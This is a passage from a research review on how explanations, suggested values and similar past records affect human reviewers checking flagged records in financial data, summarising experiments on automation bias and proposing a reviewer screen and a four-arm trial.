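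Their conclusions differ partly because they measured different outcomes. If Amarasinghe and colleagues had measured only accuracy, they would have concluded that the score improved decisions, but because they also measured money lost, they concluded that its main benefit was saving time.

The share of fraud explains why accuracy was so much higher in 2024, because most payments were legitimate and analysts approved most of them. It does not by itself explain why the score had opposite effects. If we apply the analysts' error rates from 2021 to a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy still falls with the score, from about 77% to 72%. If we apply the 2024 error rates to a sample with 50% fraud, it still rises, from about 65% to 69%.

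Sample size probably contributed. With 200 payments in each condition, the 95% interval for the 11-point drop in 2021 runs from about 1 to 21 points. Practice may have mattered too, because the analysts had more experience with the task by the later study and saw the conditions in a fixed order in both studies. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the fake ones. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear exactly how much each one mattered.

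### Explanations that score well but do not help

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tests whether the choice of Shapley formulation makes a difference to people. The formulations fill in absent columns differently, which can completely change which columns appear responsible for a flag.

The study's 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five tables covering maternal health, personal credit, home-equity loans, incomes and card payments. Participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four most important columns and short reasons in words, for example that the person's age was high. In a comparison condition, they saw no explanation.

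None of the eight formulations significantly changed accuracy. The estimated odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds with no explanation. By these estimates, someone who is right 70% of the time without an explanation would be right 64% to 74% of the time with one. The estimates are uncertain. The 95% interval for the most favourable formulation runs from about 0.8 to 1.7 times the odds, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

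Confidence rose more clearly. The odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times as high with the formulation that fills in likely values given the columns present. This formulation made people more confident but not more accurate, even though it accounts for correlations, which might seem useful for securities data. Errors in the model's score affected accuracy far more than any explanation did, and people were much less likely to decide correctly when the score was further from the truth.

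The study also compares people's ratings with metrics that researchers use to evaluate explanations automatically. Sparsity measures how far an explanation concentrates the blame on a few columns. An insertion test removes all columns, restores them in order of importance, and measures how quickly the model becomes certain again. Three formulations show how little these metrics have to do with clarity:

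| Source of values for absent columns | Average rank for sparsity (1 is best) | Insertion score (1 is best) | Odds of a "clear" rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records with model scores in a chosen range | 2.2 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Zeros | 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Past values, drawn separately for each column | 5.0 | 0.75 | 1.52 |

The odds are relative to the average explanation. The formulation with the best automatic scores was among the most confusing. The clearest formulation had only moderate sparsity and one of the two lowest insertion scores. In individual cases, no metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and people were less confident when explanations were sparser.

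Participants saw only four columns with every formulation, so the display may have hidden part of the benefit of sparsity. Even so, these metrics cannot replace a test with reviewers, although they can show whether an explanation matches the model, which helps find faults in the software. Clarity ratings are not enough either, because the clearest explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

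### What security analysts say and what they can explain

Security analysts watch company networks for attacks and, like data reviewers, receive many alerts that turn out to be harmless. For *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who did or supported this work. They showed the interviewees an alert from a fixed rule and an alert from a neural network. They presented the neural network alert without an explanation, with a SHAP explanation and with a LIME explanation. Each explanation listed the three most important columns.

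The analysts Eriksson and Grov interviewed liked that the explanations pointed out columns they would not have checked. One expected to work faster by starting with the most important columns. But as a group they saw no advantage in analysis time for either kind of alert, and did not find the explanations sufficient for a decision. Many wanted to understand the model better than SHAP or LIME allowed. They also asked for information from outside the alert, such as which machines were involved, how often the model had been right before, and what earlier analyses of similar alerts had found. The study did not measure decisions, so it does not show whether the explanations or the extra information would improve them.

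People can favor explanations that make their decisions worse. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants were consistently willing to accept a model's output despite lower accuracy if the explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. A convincing explanation might therefore lead reviewers to accept more wrong flags.

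People can also make the right decision without knowing why it is right. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own company's systems. For each one, they had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words.

The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases, or 83%. Four of the six alarms were false, so someone who dismissed them all would have been right 67% of the time. The analysts also gave a correct explanation for only 22 of their 60 correct decisions. One alarm resulted from ordinary work by software developers. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed it, but only one could say why it was harmless.

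After the exercise, analysts often complained that information was missing, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's device database. The three who performed best compared several log fields with that database and looked for patterns across events. Analysts with long experience or high confidence did not reliably give good explanations.

Moosmann and colleagues did not test software-generated explanations, so their results do not show whether these would have helped. The results do suggest a possible benefit that the fraud experiments could not detect, because those experiments scored whether people made the right decision, not whether they understood what was wrong with the record. A correct cell flag could improve a data reviewer's inquiry to a bank, even if the reviewer would have sent one anyway.

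### What a suggested value does

Two biases could affect how reviewers use an expected value. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number seen earlier. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's recommendation. In the running example, a reviewer may correctly reject the reported 4 and then accept the rebuilt 1.33, although the true value is 0.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overall accuracy is not enough to measure this, because a reviewer who accepts every suggestion may still do well if most suggestions are correct. A study therefore has to count separately how often reviewers leave wrong suggestions in place and how often they change correct ones.

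The experiment closest to a reviewer's task measures both. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online platform to find greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports. For each of ten tables, participants saw a value that appeared to come from an AI system and decided whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared these values themselves to control which ones were wrong.

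Participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they reported. Beck and colleagues had predicted this from survey research showing that people learn to give answers that spare them follow-up questions. A bonus for good performance made no consistent difference. The strongest predictor of performance was participants' attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier in an apparently unrelated survey. Sceptical participants found errors more reliably, while those who favoured automation relied on the suggestions too much.

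Similarly, in surveys that interview the same people repeatedly, interviewers sometimes remind respondents of their previous answer before asking about their current situation. This helps respondents remember and prevents spurious changes in the data. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, studied cases where the previous answer was false, comparing respondents' answers with official records of welfare payments.

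Eggs and Jäckle found that a large proportion of respondents confirmed the false information about their own lives. Respondents with more complicated payment histories were more likely to confirm it. Signs of carelessness elsewhere in the interview did not predict confirmation, which suggests that the difficulty of the question was the main cause. A bank could similarly confirm a wrong correction proposed in an inquiry, especially if the holding is complicated and takes time to check.

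We can't estimate from either study how often data reviewers would accept a wrong expected value. Beck and colleagues' participants had the source table in front of them, whereas a reviewer often has to ask the bank. But reviewers also see the reported value and the model's flag, which may encourage more careful checking, and they are professionally responsible for the data. The studies support the more limited prediction that reviewers will accept some wrong suggestions, and more of them when checking or correcting a value takes more work.

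How much this matters depends on how good the suggestions are. Suppose that a reviewer without suggestions finds the right value for a share *u* of the wrong cells, and that a share *s* of the suggestions is correct. The reviewer accepts every correct suggestion and a share *w* of the wrong ones, and does as well as before on the remaining cells. The share of cells with the right value is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *w*)*u*

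This is higher than *u* only if *w* is below *s*(1 − *u*) / ((1 − *s*)*u*). The table gives this limit for two reviewers:

| Correct suggestions | Limit for a reviewer who is right 70% of the time alone | Limit for a reviewer who is right 90% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 3% |
| 40% | 29% | 7% |
| 60% | 64% | 17% |
| 80% | no limit | 44% |

When 40% of the suggestions are correct, for example, they make the better reviewer less accurate if that reviewer accepts more than 7% of the wrong ones. Suggestions are therefore riskiest for skilled reviewers and for columns that the model predicts badly, such as the categorical columns in the Bundesbank's fund holdings. The calculation also leaves out correct cells that the model flagged by mistake, where accepting a different value always introduces an error.

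Wrong suggestions can also make errors harder to find later. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that errors are more systematic when people start from a computer's suggestions than when they work alone. Two reviewers who see the same wrong expected value may both accept it, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. If the institution then trains its next model on the corrected table, that model will learn to repeat the earlier model's mistakes.

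## Whether similar past records improve decisions

Researchers call an explanation example-based if it consists of similar or typical cases. They have tested such explanations on people in three ways, with different results:

- **Ratings:** people generally find similar cases useful and convincing.
- **Accuracy:** on average, people who see examples with a model's prediction do about as well as people who see only the prediction.
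- **Reliance:** examples have helped people reject wrong predictions in some experiments and led them to accept more in others.

As in the studies of column contributions, nearly all participants judged a classifier's predictions, not anomaly flags.

### The average effect on accuracy

The broadest recent evidence is a meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It combines 33 studies from 27 articles in which people classified cases. The table gives the differences in accuracy, in units of the standard deviation between participants.

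| What people saw | Compared with | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and any explanation | No help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and any explanation | Prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Prediction and examples | Prediction alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Prediction and contributions of columns, words or image regions | Prediction alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
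| Prediction and counterfactuals | Prediction alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Most of the benefit comes from the prediction. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, examples add about one point, with an interval from a loss of two points to a gain of four. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly, so these figures don't show that contributions work better than examples.

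Reported benefits were larger in studies with a high risk of bias. For all explanations together, the gain over the prediction alone was 0.28 in these studies and 0.05 in those with a low risk. When Haag removed the high-risk studies, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

The meta-analysis leaves out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because what they learn in one can affect the next. The most favourable table experiment below has this kind of design. The meta-analysis also leaves out studies that showed explanations only after a decision, to help people with later decisions.

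Learning from feedback may matter a great deal. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses an earlier collection of experiments. In the few studies that gave people feedback, people working with a model tended to do better than either people or the model alone, especially if they also saw explanations. Data reviewers who find out how each inquiry ended get such feedback, so past cases may help them more than they help study participants who never find out whether they were right.

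Some recent results are more favourable to examples. *Task-Driven Explanation Strategies* (Wang, Dai and Jin, 2026) compared examples with feature-based explanations in two behavioural experiments with 616 people in total. People performed better with examples in decision tasks and with feature-based explanations in creative tasks. Brain recordings from two smaller experiments suggested that examples reduced mental effort in the decision tasks. The comparison does not show how much either kind of explanation helps beyond the prediction alone.

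### Ratings of similar cases

Much of this research goes back to *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, 2003). Participants saw predictions of whether people leaving a pub were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Each prediction came with a similar past case, a rule or no explanation, and participants rated how convincing it was. According to *Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, past cases clearly beat rules.

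Gates and colleagues also describe a 2006 study by Doyle and colleagues of three tasks, including deciding whether to admit patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection, to hospital or discharge them. The software tended to show past cases nearer the boundary between the two decisions, even when another case was more similar. Such cases can be stronger arguments. For example, if a hospital safely discharged a sicker patient, it can probably discharge this one. Similarly, a confirmed holding with a larger raw value is a better reason to dismiss a flag than one with a smaller value. Participants favoured these cases for bronchiolitis but not for the other two tasks, perhaps because those were simpler.

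Doyle and colleagues also tested counterexamples, which are similar cases with the opposite outcome. These had little effect overall, but participants found them useful when they thought the recommendation was wrong.

Gates and colleagues returned to the alcohol task with 89 participants. Each saw 12 predictions based on five columns: gender, build, alcohol consumed, food eaten and length of visit. About half of the predictions were wrong, and participants did not learn which. Each participant saw each of four displays three times:

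- the most similar past case
- the same case with a table of similarities and differences
- the same case with a written comparison
- the most similar case over the limit beside the most similar case under it

Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the explanation gave good information for assessing the system, was convincing, and made them willing to trust the system's future decisions. The display with the table scored about 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than the pair of opposite cases on all three questions. The single case and the written comparison also scored higher than the pair on all three, after controlling for wrong predictions and case similarity. Adding a comparison to the single case made no significant difference.

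Some participants entered all the data at once, while others answered questions that led step by step to the matching case. The method of entry did not affect the ratings, so participants apparently judged the case and not how the system had found it.

Convincingness ratings are a poor measure of how well a display helps people judge predictions, so they are a weak reason to leave out counterexamples. When half of the predictions are wrong, an ideal display would score 5 (very convincing) for the right ones and 1 (not at all convincing) for the wrong ones, an average of 3. All four displays in the experiment averaged above 3, so the ideal display would have ranked last for convincingness.

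The pair of opposite cases may have scored lower because it gave participants a reason to doubt the prediction, which was wrong half of the time. A better measure would be the gap between a display's ratings for right and wrong predictions. Wrong predictions affected all three ratings, apparently lowering them, but Gates and colleagues do not report the gap for each display.

Early research often aimed to increase users' confidence. Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle (2005) evaluated how well past cases give users confidence in a system in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right*. For data checking, confidence is useful only if it rises for correct flags and falls for false ones.

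### Decisions about loans and incomes

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject loan applications with 11 columns. They randomly assigned participants to six groups. One group saw only the application, and another also saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw all of this plus one kind of explanation: the three most similar past applications, column contributions, a rule, or counterfactuals. Everyone practised on eight applications with feedback, then judged eight more without it. The model was right on five of the second eight.

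Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. Column contributions and counterfactuals came closest to significance, with p-values of 0.035 and 0.015 against a threshold of 0.01. Similar applications showed no such tendency.

One likely reason is that the screen showed the model's prediction for each similar application, not the true outcome. Models usually treat similar records alike, so three rejected neighbours show that the model is consistent but not that it is right. Cau and Spano had expected people might follow the majority among the neighbours instead of studying each one. In written comments, 11 participants called the examples easy to understand and quick to compare, while 11 said the examples lacked detail and were hard to trust fully.

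The model's confidence had a much clearer effect. The odds that people agreed with the model were about 3.4 times as high when its confidence was high. Yet in the eight test cases, only two of the four high-confidence predictions were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. If a reviewer's screen shows both a confidence bar and similar records, the bar may therefore influence decisions more than it should.

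In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed people the true outcomes and got better results. Half of their 26 participants judged from nine columns whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the others guessed people's professions from online biographies. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases again while thinking aloud, this time with the model's prediction and an explanation.

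For half of the cases, the explanation showed the contributions of columns or words. For the other half, it showed the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The model was right on 10 of the 16 cases (62.5%).

| Task | Alone | With contributions | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

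When shown similar cases, participants did better than they did alone and better than the model did alone. Copying the true answers from those cases would have scored only about 63% on incomes and 60% on biographies, so copying alone can't explain the result. The improvement over working alone was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) and marginally so for incomes (p = 0.07).

The two kinds of explanation differed mainly when the model was wrong. Across both tasks, when the model was right, participants were right 88% of the time with either explanation. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 40% to 21% after participants saw contributions, but only from 49% to 44% after they saw similar cases.

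These results need confirmation, and Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory. Most of the 26 participants had considerable experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them examine the cases more carefully than usual. No group saw the prediction without an explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the similar cases from that of the prediction.

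Other experiments have been less favourable to examples. Chen and colleagues cite one by Wang and Yin in which examples supported appropriate reliance less well than column contributions did. Cau and Spano cite a stock-trading experiment in which people followed the model's confident but wrong predictions more often when they saw examples than when they saw column contributions or rules.

### Experiments with images

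Experiments with pictures of handwritten digits suggest that showing people examples of similar cases can make a model's errors seem less wrong. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments in which 349 people took part. Participants judged wrong classifications to be more correct when they saw similar cases. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) found that examples affected only how people perceived errors, across three studies of models that were wrong between 3% and 60% of the time.

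If a network mistakes a badly written 9 for a 4, the most similar 4s in its training data probably look like badly written 9s too, and seeing them makes the mistake more understandable. This is not necessarily harmful, because people can find an error reasonable and still reject it. Kenny and colleagues therefore asked about correctness and reasonableness separately.

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, measured how people responded to a model's wrong suggestions. Their 274 participants identified birds in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of each species. For each photograph, they gave an answer, saw the model's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The model was right on seven of the 12. Some participants also saw highlighted image regions, the two most similar training photographs, or both. The similar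 photographs were not labelled with their species.

Two rates describe how people responded when they disagreed with the model:

correct switches = (wrong first answers changed to the model's correct one) / (all wrong first answers where the model was right)

correct refusals = (right first answers kept) / (all right first answers where the model was wrong)

| What people saw | Final accuracy | Correct switches | Correct refusals |
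|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 66.9% | 41% | 89% |
| With highlighted regions | 65.5% | 33% | 84% |
| With similar photographs | 65.4% | 49% | 79% |
| With both | 63.4% | 50% | 73% |

None of the explanations improved final accuracy. People who saw similar photographs, with or without highlighting, correctly refused the model's suggestion significantly less often than people who saw only the suggestion. They correctly switched to it more often than people who saw only highlighted regions. The examples therefore seem to have made people more willing to follow the model whether it was right or wrong.

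Accuracy alone would hide this pattern, because it rose from first to final answer by 7.3 points with similar photographs and 7.2 points with the suggestion alone. Which rate matters more depends on how often the model is wrong. Reviewers of flagged records see mostly false alarms, so the rate of correct refusals matters more for them.

In a second task, participants guessed the model's suggestion from the explanation alone. When the suggestion was wrong, their guesses were about 34 points more accurate with good examples than with good highlighting. People could therefore tell what the model would answer, but this did not help them judge whether the answer was right.

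Some other image experiments found harm, but Casolin and colleagues cite one by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people identify wrong advice. They also cite a clinical comparison by Du and colleagues, in which examples and contributions did not differ significantly in how often people accepted recommendations.

The choice of examples matters too. Ford and Keane (2025) tested this with handwritten Kannada digits in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*. They showed 36 classifications, half of them wrong, to 98 people. Each classification came with three training images of the predicted digit. One group saw the closest images according to the network, and the other saw typical ones.

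To find typical images, the method takes the median of each pixel over all training images of a digit. It then selects the images closest to this median in the regions that matter most for recognising the digit. The selected images were further from the image under review than the ordinary neighbours were, but closer to the median.

People who saw typical images were faster and more accurate than people who saw the closest images. On a five-point scale for correctness, they rated the model's wrong answers 2.49, while the other group rated them 2.83. Both groups rated right answers almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.35. Typical images made it easier to see that a digit did not belong to the predicted class. The experiment had no group without examples, so it does not show whether people needed any.

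### What carries over to tables

The experiments with tables used only five to 11 columns. Wider tables take much longer to compare than pictures, so any benefit that depends on quickly noticing a mismatch will probably be smaller unless the screen marks the differences. Cau and Spano highlighted the values that differed between applications, but accuracy did not improve.

Showing typical records may also work for flagged records in tables. In the running example, placing the misreported holding beside a few typical holdings with a raw value of 4 would show a reviewer that its amounts are inconsistent. The reviewer would have to compare whole rows, because the raw values alone would match.

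The information attached to each example is probably as important in tables as in images:

| Experiment | What people learned about each similar case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The model's prediction and the true outcome | Better than people or the model alone |
| Cau and Spano | The model's prediction | No significant difference in accuracy |
| Casolin and colleagues | Neither | No gain in accuracy, fewer correct refusals |

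The experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and comparison groups, so true outcomes may not be the only reason for the better result. But true outcomes are the only item in the table that shows whether the model was right about similar cases. For flagged records, the equivalent is whether someone confirmed an error in the earlier record or dismissed the flag.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, lists 13 studies that measure over-reliance and only eight that measure under-reliance. Both matter for flagged records because over-reliance leads to a pointless inquiry and under-reliance leaves an error in the data.

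### Comparison with what the reviewer knows

The comments Chen and colleagues recorded show how similar cases can support a person's own judgement. Participants who felt sure of an answer often ignored the model. One rejected a prediction because they knew that some truck drivers earn a good deal. Similar cases interfered less with this kind of reasoning than contributions did, because participants could read the record first and look at the explanation afterwards. Contributions drew their attention to particular columns or words and made some doubt their first impression.

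Participants could also learn something new from similar cases. The model predicted "teacher" for one biography. A participant saw that it mentioned the same kind of prestigious art venues as two similar biographies, both of professors, and correctly rejected the prediction.

Tables may offer fewer such clues because every row has the same columns. In the clearest comparison, the participant's first answer was wrong, the model was right, and the model had been right about only one of the two neighbours. Participants switched to the correct answer in five of nine such decisions about biographies but in none of six about incomes. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a note on why someone confirmed or dismissed a past flag could be more useful than the record's values alone.

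Comparing a flagged record with similar past ones requires knowledge of the subject. Ford and Keane (2022) studied how expertise affects people's understanding of examples, and found that non-experts struggled when the examples used unfamiliar symbols. A new reviewer may not know which differences between two holdings matter.

Expertise does not fully protect people from wrong suggestions either. Casolin and colleagues cite a bird experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which experts were more easily misled when good examples accompanied a wrong suggestion. In Casolin and colleagues' own experiment, reliance differed between kinds of explanation only among participants who were good at the task, although the evidence for this was weak.

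### Evidence of how often the model is right

Similar cases with known outcomes also show how reliable the model is for this kind of record. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants could see whether the model had been right about the two similar cases. The table covers the 78 decisions, across both tasks, in which participants saw similar cases and the model was wrong about the case under review.

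| The model's predictions for the neighbours | Decisions | Participants right alone | Participants right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 65% | 87% |
| One wrong | 22 | 45% | 23% |
| Both right | 33 | 39% | 27% |

Participants nearly always rejected the model's prediction when it had been wrong about both neighbours. Two wrong neighbours were a very good sign of an error, because they never occurred in the 130 decisions where the model was right. But most of the wrong predictions lacked this sign, and on those predictions participants did worse than they had alone.

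The same signal would be much weaker for an anomaly detector, because most flags are false alarms. Banks confirmed only 17% of the flags from the best detector for money market trades at the European Central Bank. Even if a flag's outcome were unrelated to the outcomes of similar past flags, its two neighbours would both be false alarms 69% of the time (0.83 × 0.83). A reviewer who dismissed every flag with two false-alarm neighbours would then dismiss 69% of the real errors.

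Two confirmed errors would be more informative, since they would occur together by chance only about 3% of the time. A larger group of neighbours gives a better estimate of the local error rate. The simulated fraud analyst used by Weerts and colleagues often needed at least 20. The participants in these experiments saw only two or three, so it is unclear how well people use a summary of many neighbours.

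### False reassurance

The last two rows of the table also show that examples can wrongly reassure people. Participants followed the model more often when it had been right about one or both neighbours, even though it was wrong about the case in front of them. Two correct neighbours are weak evidence, because a model that is right about only 60% of similar records will be right about both neighbours 36% of the time.

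Similar past records shown with a flagged record can make a false alarm seem justified if they contained errors, or make a real error seem harmless if they were ordinary.

Adding a counterexample could reduce the problem, even though participants in the alcohol experiment gave lower ratings to the display that included one. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often reviewers dismiss real errors and accept false alarms with and without the counterexample.

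Showing how close each match is may also help. In the alcohol experiment, the similarity of the past case affected how convincing people found it, and poor matches seemed to convince them less. However, they compared only five columns, and poor matches may be harder to notice in records with more columns.

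## Assembling the screen and trialling it with reviewers

No published experiment seems to have tested cell flags, expected values and similar past records together on flagged table records. Anyone combining all three on one screen therefore has to rely on judgement for some choices and then test the result with reviewers. Projects at the European Central Bank (ECB) and a Dutch insurer offer some practical experience.

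### What the European Central Bank's users need

Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron (2021), in *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems*, divide the people who need explanations at the ECB into four roles:

| Role | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Data scientist | Whether the model relies on sensible columns, and whether its behaviour changes over time |
| Business expert | Why the model flagged this record, and what to do about it |
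| Senior decision maker | What the system gains overall, and how likely and costly its errors are |
| End user | Whether the data is still reliable, and what will change before it does |

Reviewers of flagged records are business experts, so model diagnostics belong on a separate page for data scientists. Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron also recommend running a new model alongside the existing checks at first, so that experts can get used to it.

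Their list comes from project experience, including work on the reports that banks send to their supervisors. In that work, the model predicted each value on a standardised scale, which made it possible to rank deviations across columns, and then converted its predictions back to the original units. Experts could tell a bank which value looked suspicious and what range would be plausible, and some of these inquiries led to corrections.

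A screen should show the chance of an error separately from its importance. For the ECB's securities database, Mougan, Kanellos and colleagues (2022, *Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops*) rank records by the predicted probability of an error times the amount outstanding. A €1 billion bond with a 2% chance of error therefore ranks above a €10 million bond with a 90% chance. This is a reasonable order for checking records, but a reviewer who sees only the rank may assume that the larger bond is probably wrong.

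### Two dashboards for insurance fraud

In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) built two dashboards for Achmea, a large Dutch insurer. Its model scored sick-leave policies, each described by 49 columns. Only 129 of about 40,000 policies in the data had a fraud label.

The first dashboard lists the columns in order of importance. Beside each value, a bar shows its contribution to the score, a curve shows how the score would change with a different value, and a chart shows the values in fraudulent and other policies. The second dashboard shows a few simplified rules that approximate the model's reasoning for this policy, with an indicator of how closely they match the model.

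Five fraud experts saw both the rules and the curves, and preferred the rules, which they found clear and concise. Most of the curves were almost flat because no single column had much effect on the score.

The bars, curves and rules showed different columns as most important. The experts trusted these explanations anyway and did not question them even when the researchers encouraged it. They also mistook the explanations for causes. A reviewer's screen should therefore not show several kinds of column importance side by side in the hope that reviewers will notice contradictions.

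The system had also filled some gaps in the data with values such as 9999, which distorted the charts and produced a rule about sickness lasting "less than 50 years". The rule merely separated real values from filled-in ones. A screen should label filled-in values or leave the gaps blank.

*Detecting and Explaining Potential Financial Fraud Cases in Invoice Data* (Hamelers, 2021) presents a similar tool designed for the Dutch government's auditors. Three auditors used it to review flagged invoices. They relied mainly on the complete record, which they used to confirm the prediction, and on the five columns that most influenced the score. They rarely used the charts. All three asked for similar outliers to be grouped so that they could check a few from each group instead of every one.

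### A procedure for the screen

The following order suits a reviewer who has to decide whether to dismiss an alert, ask the bank or correct a value.

| Step | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show the record with its suspicious cells shaded, in original units | The reviewer can start with the right cell and describe it to the bank | ECB experience |
| 2. Show about ten columns, with the rest one click away | Few people can compare hundreds of columns | Number: judgement. Access to the full record: auditors' use |
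| 3. Ask for a provisional decision | The reviewer thinks before seeing the model's value | Experiments in other fields, with mixed results |
| 4. Reveal a range for each flagged cell, or state why there is none | A single number hides uncertainty | Judgement |
| 5. Reveal three to five past records in the same columns | The reviewer can compare values by reading down | Judgement |
| 6. Mark each past record's status in words | An unchecked record may contain the same error | Judgement |
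| 7. Save the final decision and the evidence for it | Later training needs to distinguish verified corrections from guesses | Judgement |

The ten columns should include those that identify the record, the flagged cells and the columns that most influence their expected values. After step 3, the main part of the screen for the misreported holding might look like this. The past records are invented, and a real screen would use euros.

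| | Status | Raw value | Market value | Nominal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged record | Under review | **4** | 0 | 0 |
| Expected range | Model, from the other two amounts | −1.3 to 1.3 | | |
| Bank B, last month | Confirmed by the bank | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Bank C, last month | Passed automatic rules only | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bank D, last year | Confirmed error, corrected to 0.1 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

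The expected row is blank for unflagged cells, so reviewers do not treat every difference as an error. The search for clean records should exclude the flagged cell, while a separate search of past alerts can find the confirmed error. Each row should show how close the match is.

The shading should change gradually with the strength of the evidence. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a yes-or-no mark can influence people. In its experiment, veterinary radiologists saw a model's confidence for each possible finding in an X-ray, plus a red triangle if that confidence was at least 60%. When they saw both from the start, they reported 20% of the findings just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it. Confidence differed by only a few points, so the triangle probably caused much of the jump.

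The screen should not label a score as a probability unless somebody has checked it against outcomes. "6 of 20 similar alerts were errors" is easier to verify than "confidence 0.83". The screen should never suggest changes that make no sense. In the ECB's securities project, Mougan and colleagues used weights to discourage suggestions such as changing the country of issue or moving an issue date to before the company existed.

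### Whether to ask for a decision first

Fogliato and colleagues also tested the order of judgement and advice. Eleven of the 19 radiologists saw the model's findings immediately. The other eight first recorded their own findings and could then revise them. Those who decided first agreed with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong. For findings on which experts usually agree, the accuracy was:

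| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from the start | 96% | 62% |
| Own decision first | 94% | 66% |

Deciding first raised accuracy by four points when the model was wrong and lowered it by two when the model was right. If these differences are real, deciding first improves overall accuracy when the model is wrong in more than a third of cases. Most anomaly flags are false alarms, which favours deciding first. But the differences are small compared with the sampling error, and only 19 people took part.

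Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so deciding first did not take noticeably longer. However, when the radiologists who decided first disagreed with the model, they changed only about 5% of their findings and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Making a provisional decision can therefore lead people to stick to their own mistakes.

Other studies also suggest that order matters. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared ordinary explanations with three ways of making people think harder. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), these methods reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but people rated the most effective ones lowest. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced ratings more when people saw them before the reviews than after.

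It seems sensible to show cell flags immediately, because they save the reviewer from searching, and to hide the expected range until the reviewer has made a provisional decision. The reviewer's options should include "cannot tell" and "ask the bank". In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), advice reduced the share of answers in which people withheld judgement by about 16 percentage points.

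### A trial with four arms

A trial can add one element at a time:

1. The record and its anomaly score
2. The same with cell flags
3. The same with expected ranges
4. The same with past records

The shortened set of columns belongs in the second arm, because the choice of columns already reveals which cells look suspicious. In every arm, reviewers make a provisional decision and then a final one. In the first two arms, they see nothing new between the two decisions, so comparing the decisions shows how much a second look helps by itself.

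Measuring reliance requires a first decision, made before the reviewer sees the advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) notes that without it, nobody can tell whether a person who agrees with a recommendation followed it or would have made the same choice anyway. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls the sequence of decision, advice and final decision a classic design.

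The trial needs cases in which the explanation is wrong. One possible set of 60 flagged records is:

| Type of record | Number | Cell flag | Suggested value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed past error | 12 | Right | Right |
| Seeded error | 12 | Right | Right |
| Error with the wrong cell flagged | 6 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Error with a bad suggestion | 6 | Right | Wrong |
| True but unusual record | 12 | Marks a rare true value | Wrong |
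| Ordinary record, false alarm | 12 | Wrong | Wrong |

The seeded errors should include realistic mistakes such as wrong units and copied values. The faulty explanations should be ones the system produced, since invented ones may be easier to spot. Reviewers should not get past errors they handled themselves.

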